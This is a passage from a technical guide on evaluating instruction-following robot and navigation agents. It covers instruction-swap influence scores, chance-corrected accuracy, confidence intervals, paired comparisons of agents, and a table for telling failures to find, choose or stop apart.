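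**Swap the instruction.** Leave the scene alone and ask for something else in it. Suppose A and B are two objects that the agent can reach equally well. The influence of the words is

I = Pr(goes to A | told A) − Pr(goes to A | told B).

An instruction's influence is 1 for an agent that always follows it and 0 for one that ignores it. If a robot arm goes to the soup 90% of the time when told to fetch the soup and 85% of the time when told to fetch the milk, the influence is 0.05, the difference between the two rates. Its success rate on the soup task alone would be 90%. The two requests need to be about equally hard, or a failed grasp of the milk will look like the arm ignored the instruction.

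**Moving the object** exposes an agent that returns to the object's old place, provided that the tester records where the agent went as well as whether it succeeded. Fang and colleagues plotted where Pi-0.5's gripper closed in 50 trials per instruction. The positions clustered tightly around the usual object when the instruction was the usual one, but with a new instruction, some were around the requested object and others around the usual one. A plot like this shows whether the agent is divided between two objects or reaching at random, which a success rate alone cannot show.

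**Compare with chance among the candidates.** As with the chairs in the flat, a blind choice among k candidates is right 1/k of the time. Let c be the share of correct choices among the episodes in which the agent chose a candidate at all. A score corrected for luck is

(c − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

which is 0 for blind choice and 1 for perfect choice. An agent that picks the right chair out of three 40% of the time scores only 0.10. If k varies, the tester should average 1/k over the episodes. For example, if half the episodes have 2 candidates and half have 10, a blind agent is right 30% of the time. Using the average of 6 candidates would put chance at 17% and make blind choice look like skill.

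Which objects an evaluator should count depends on which words are being tested. Counting the chairs is enough to test whether an agent understands "beside the bed", but testing whether it understands "chair" requires counting all the furniture it could have gone to.

### How many episodes are enough?

If the agent succeeds in a share s of N independent episodes, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

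s ± 1.96 · √( s(1 − s) / N ).

Tests with large language models typically run about 100 episodes. If an agent succeeds in 80 of 100, its success rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 88% (± 7.8 points).

| Success rate | Episodes | 95% margin, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | 50 | ± 13.8 |
| 80% | 100 | ± 7.8 |
| 71.9% | 1,839 | ± 2.1 |
| 40.8% | 3,669 | ± 1.6 |

The published interval for AlphaNav on RxR-CE, in the last row, is 36.9% to 44.6%, more than twice as wide as the formula suggests. This is probably because the episodes are not independent. Many take place in the same building, so an agent that misreads one odd staircase can fail a whole group of them. Results also vary between training runs. The 100 R2R-CE episodes used for GPT-6 Astra come from only ten buildings, so their true margin is probably also wider than 7.8 points.

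Repeating a test on the same episodes doesn't show how the agent would do on different ones. Dai and colleagues ran their 100 episodes three times and report a success rate of 81.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points that reflects only how much the agent varies on those episodes. Repeated runs do show how reliably the agent completes each episode. In six runs of each episode, three at each of two levels of reasoning effort, the agent always succeeded on 62% of the episodes, always failed on 8% and had mixed results on the other 30%. Someone who needs a robot to work every time would care more about the 62% than the 81.3%.

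Comparing two agents takes less data when both run the same episodes, because episodes that both pass or both fail don't affect the difference between their success rates. Suppose that out of 100 episodes, the first agent alone succeeds in 20 and the second alone in 10. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so the ten-point lead is weak evidence that the first agent is better. Dao and colleagues applied this kind of test to two ways of choosing which images to remember and found no significant difference between their success rates of 52.4% and 51.7% on 1,839 episodes.

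### Telling four kinds of failure apart

An agent can fail because it misunderstands the instruction, doesn't find the target, chooses a similar object instead, or doesn't stop when it reaches the target. Success rate counts each of these failures as 0, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

Published scores separate some types of failure. GlanceNav succeeded in 71.9% of R2R-CE episodes and came within 3 metres of the goal in 78.6%, so in 6.7% it got close enough but did not stop in time. In another 17.5%, it stopped without ever having been close. In the remaining 3.9%, it presumably ran out of steps before getting close. Those 17.5% could be failures to understand, find or choose, since there is no record of whether the agent ever saw the goal.

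Recording three things per episode is enough for a better split: whether the target was ever in view, how close the agent came to it, and where the agent stopped, if it did. Jang and Kim's labels for how an episode ends would be enough for the third. They distinguish between stopping at the target, stopping at another object of the same category, stopping at an object of a different category, and running out of time.

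| Was the target ever in view? | Did the agent come within the radius? | Where did it stop? | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Anywhere, or nowhere | To find |
| Yes | Yes or no | At another object | To choose |
| Yes | No | Nowhere | To choose, since it passed the target by |
| Yes | Yes | Nowhere, or just outside the radius | To stop |

A fourth measurement should test whether the agent understands the instruction, because an agent that misreads "bedroom" will search the wrong rooms and appear to be bad at searching. Evaluators can run a second episode from the same start, with one word of the instruction changed and all the candidates in view. The agent then doesn't have to search, so any difference between its two choices must come from the changed word or from chance.

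The BabyAI room with a red ball on each side of the agent can be used to test whether the agent follows instructions. The instruction is to pick up the ball on the left in one run and the ball on the right in the other, and the agent passes only if it picks up the correct ball both times. An agent that always takes the same ball never passes, and one that picks at random passes a quarter of the time.
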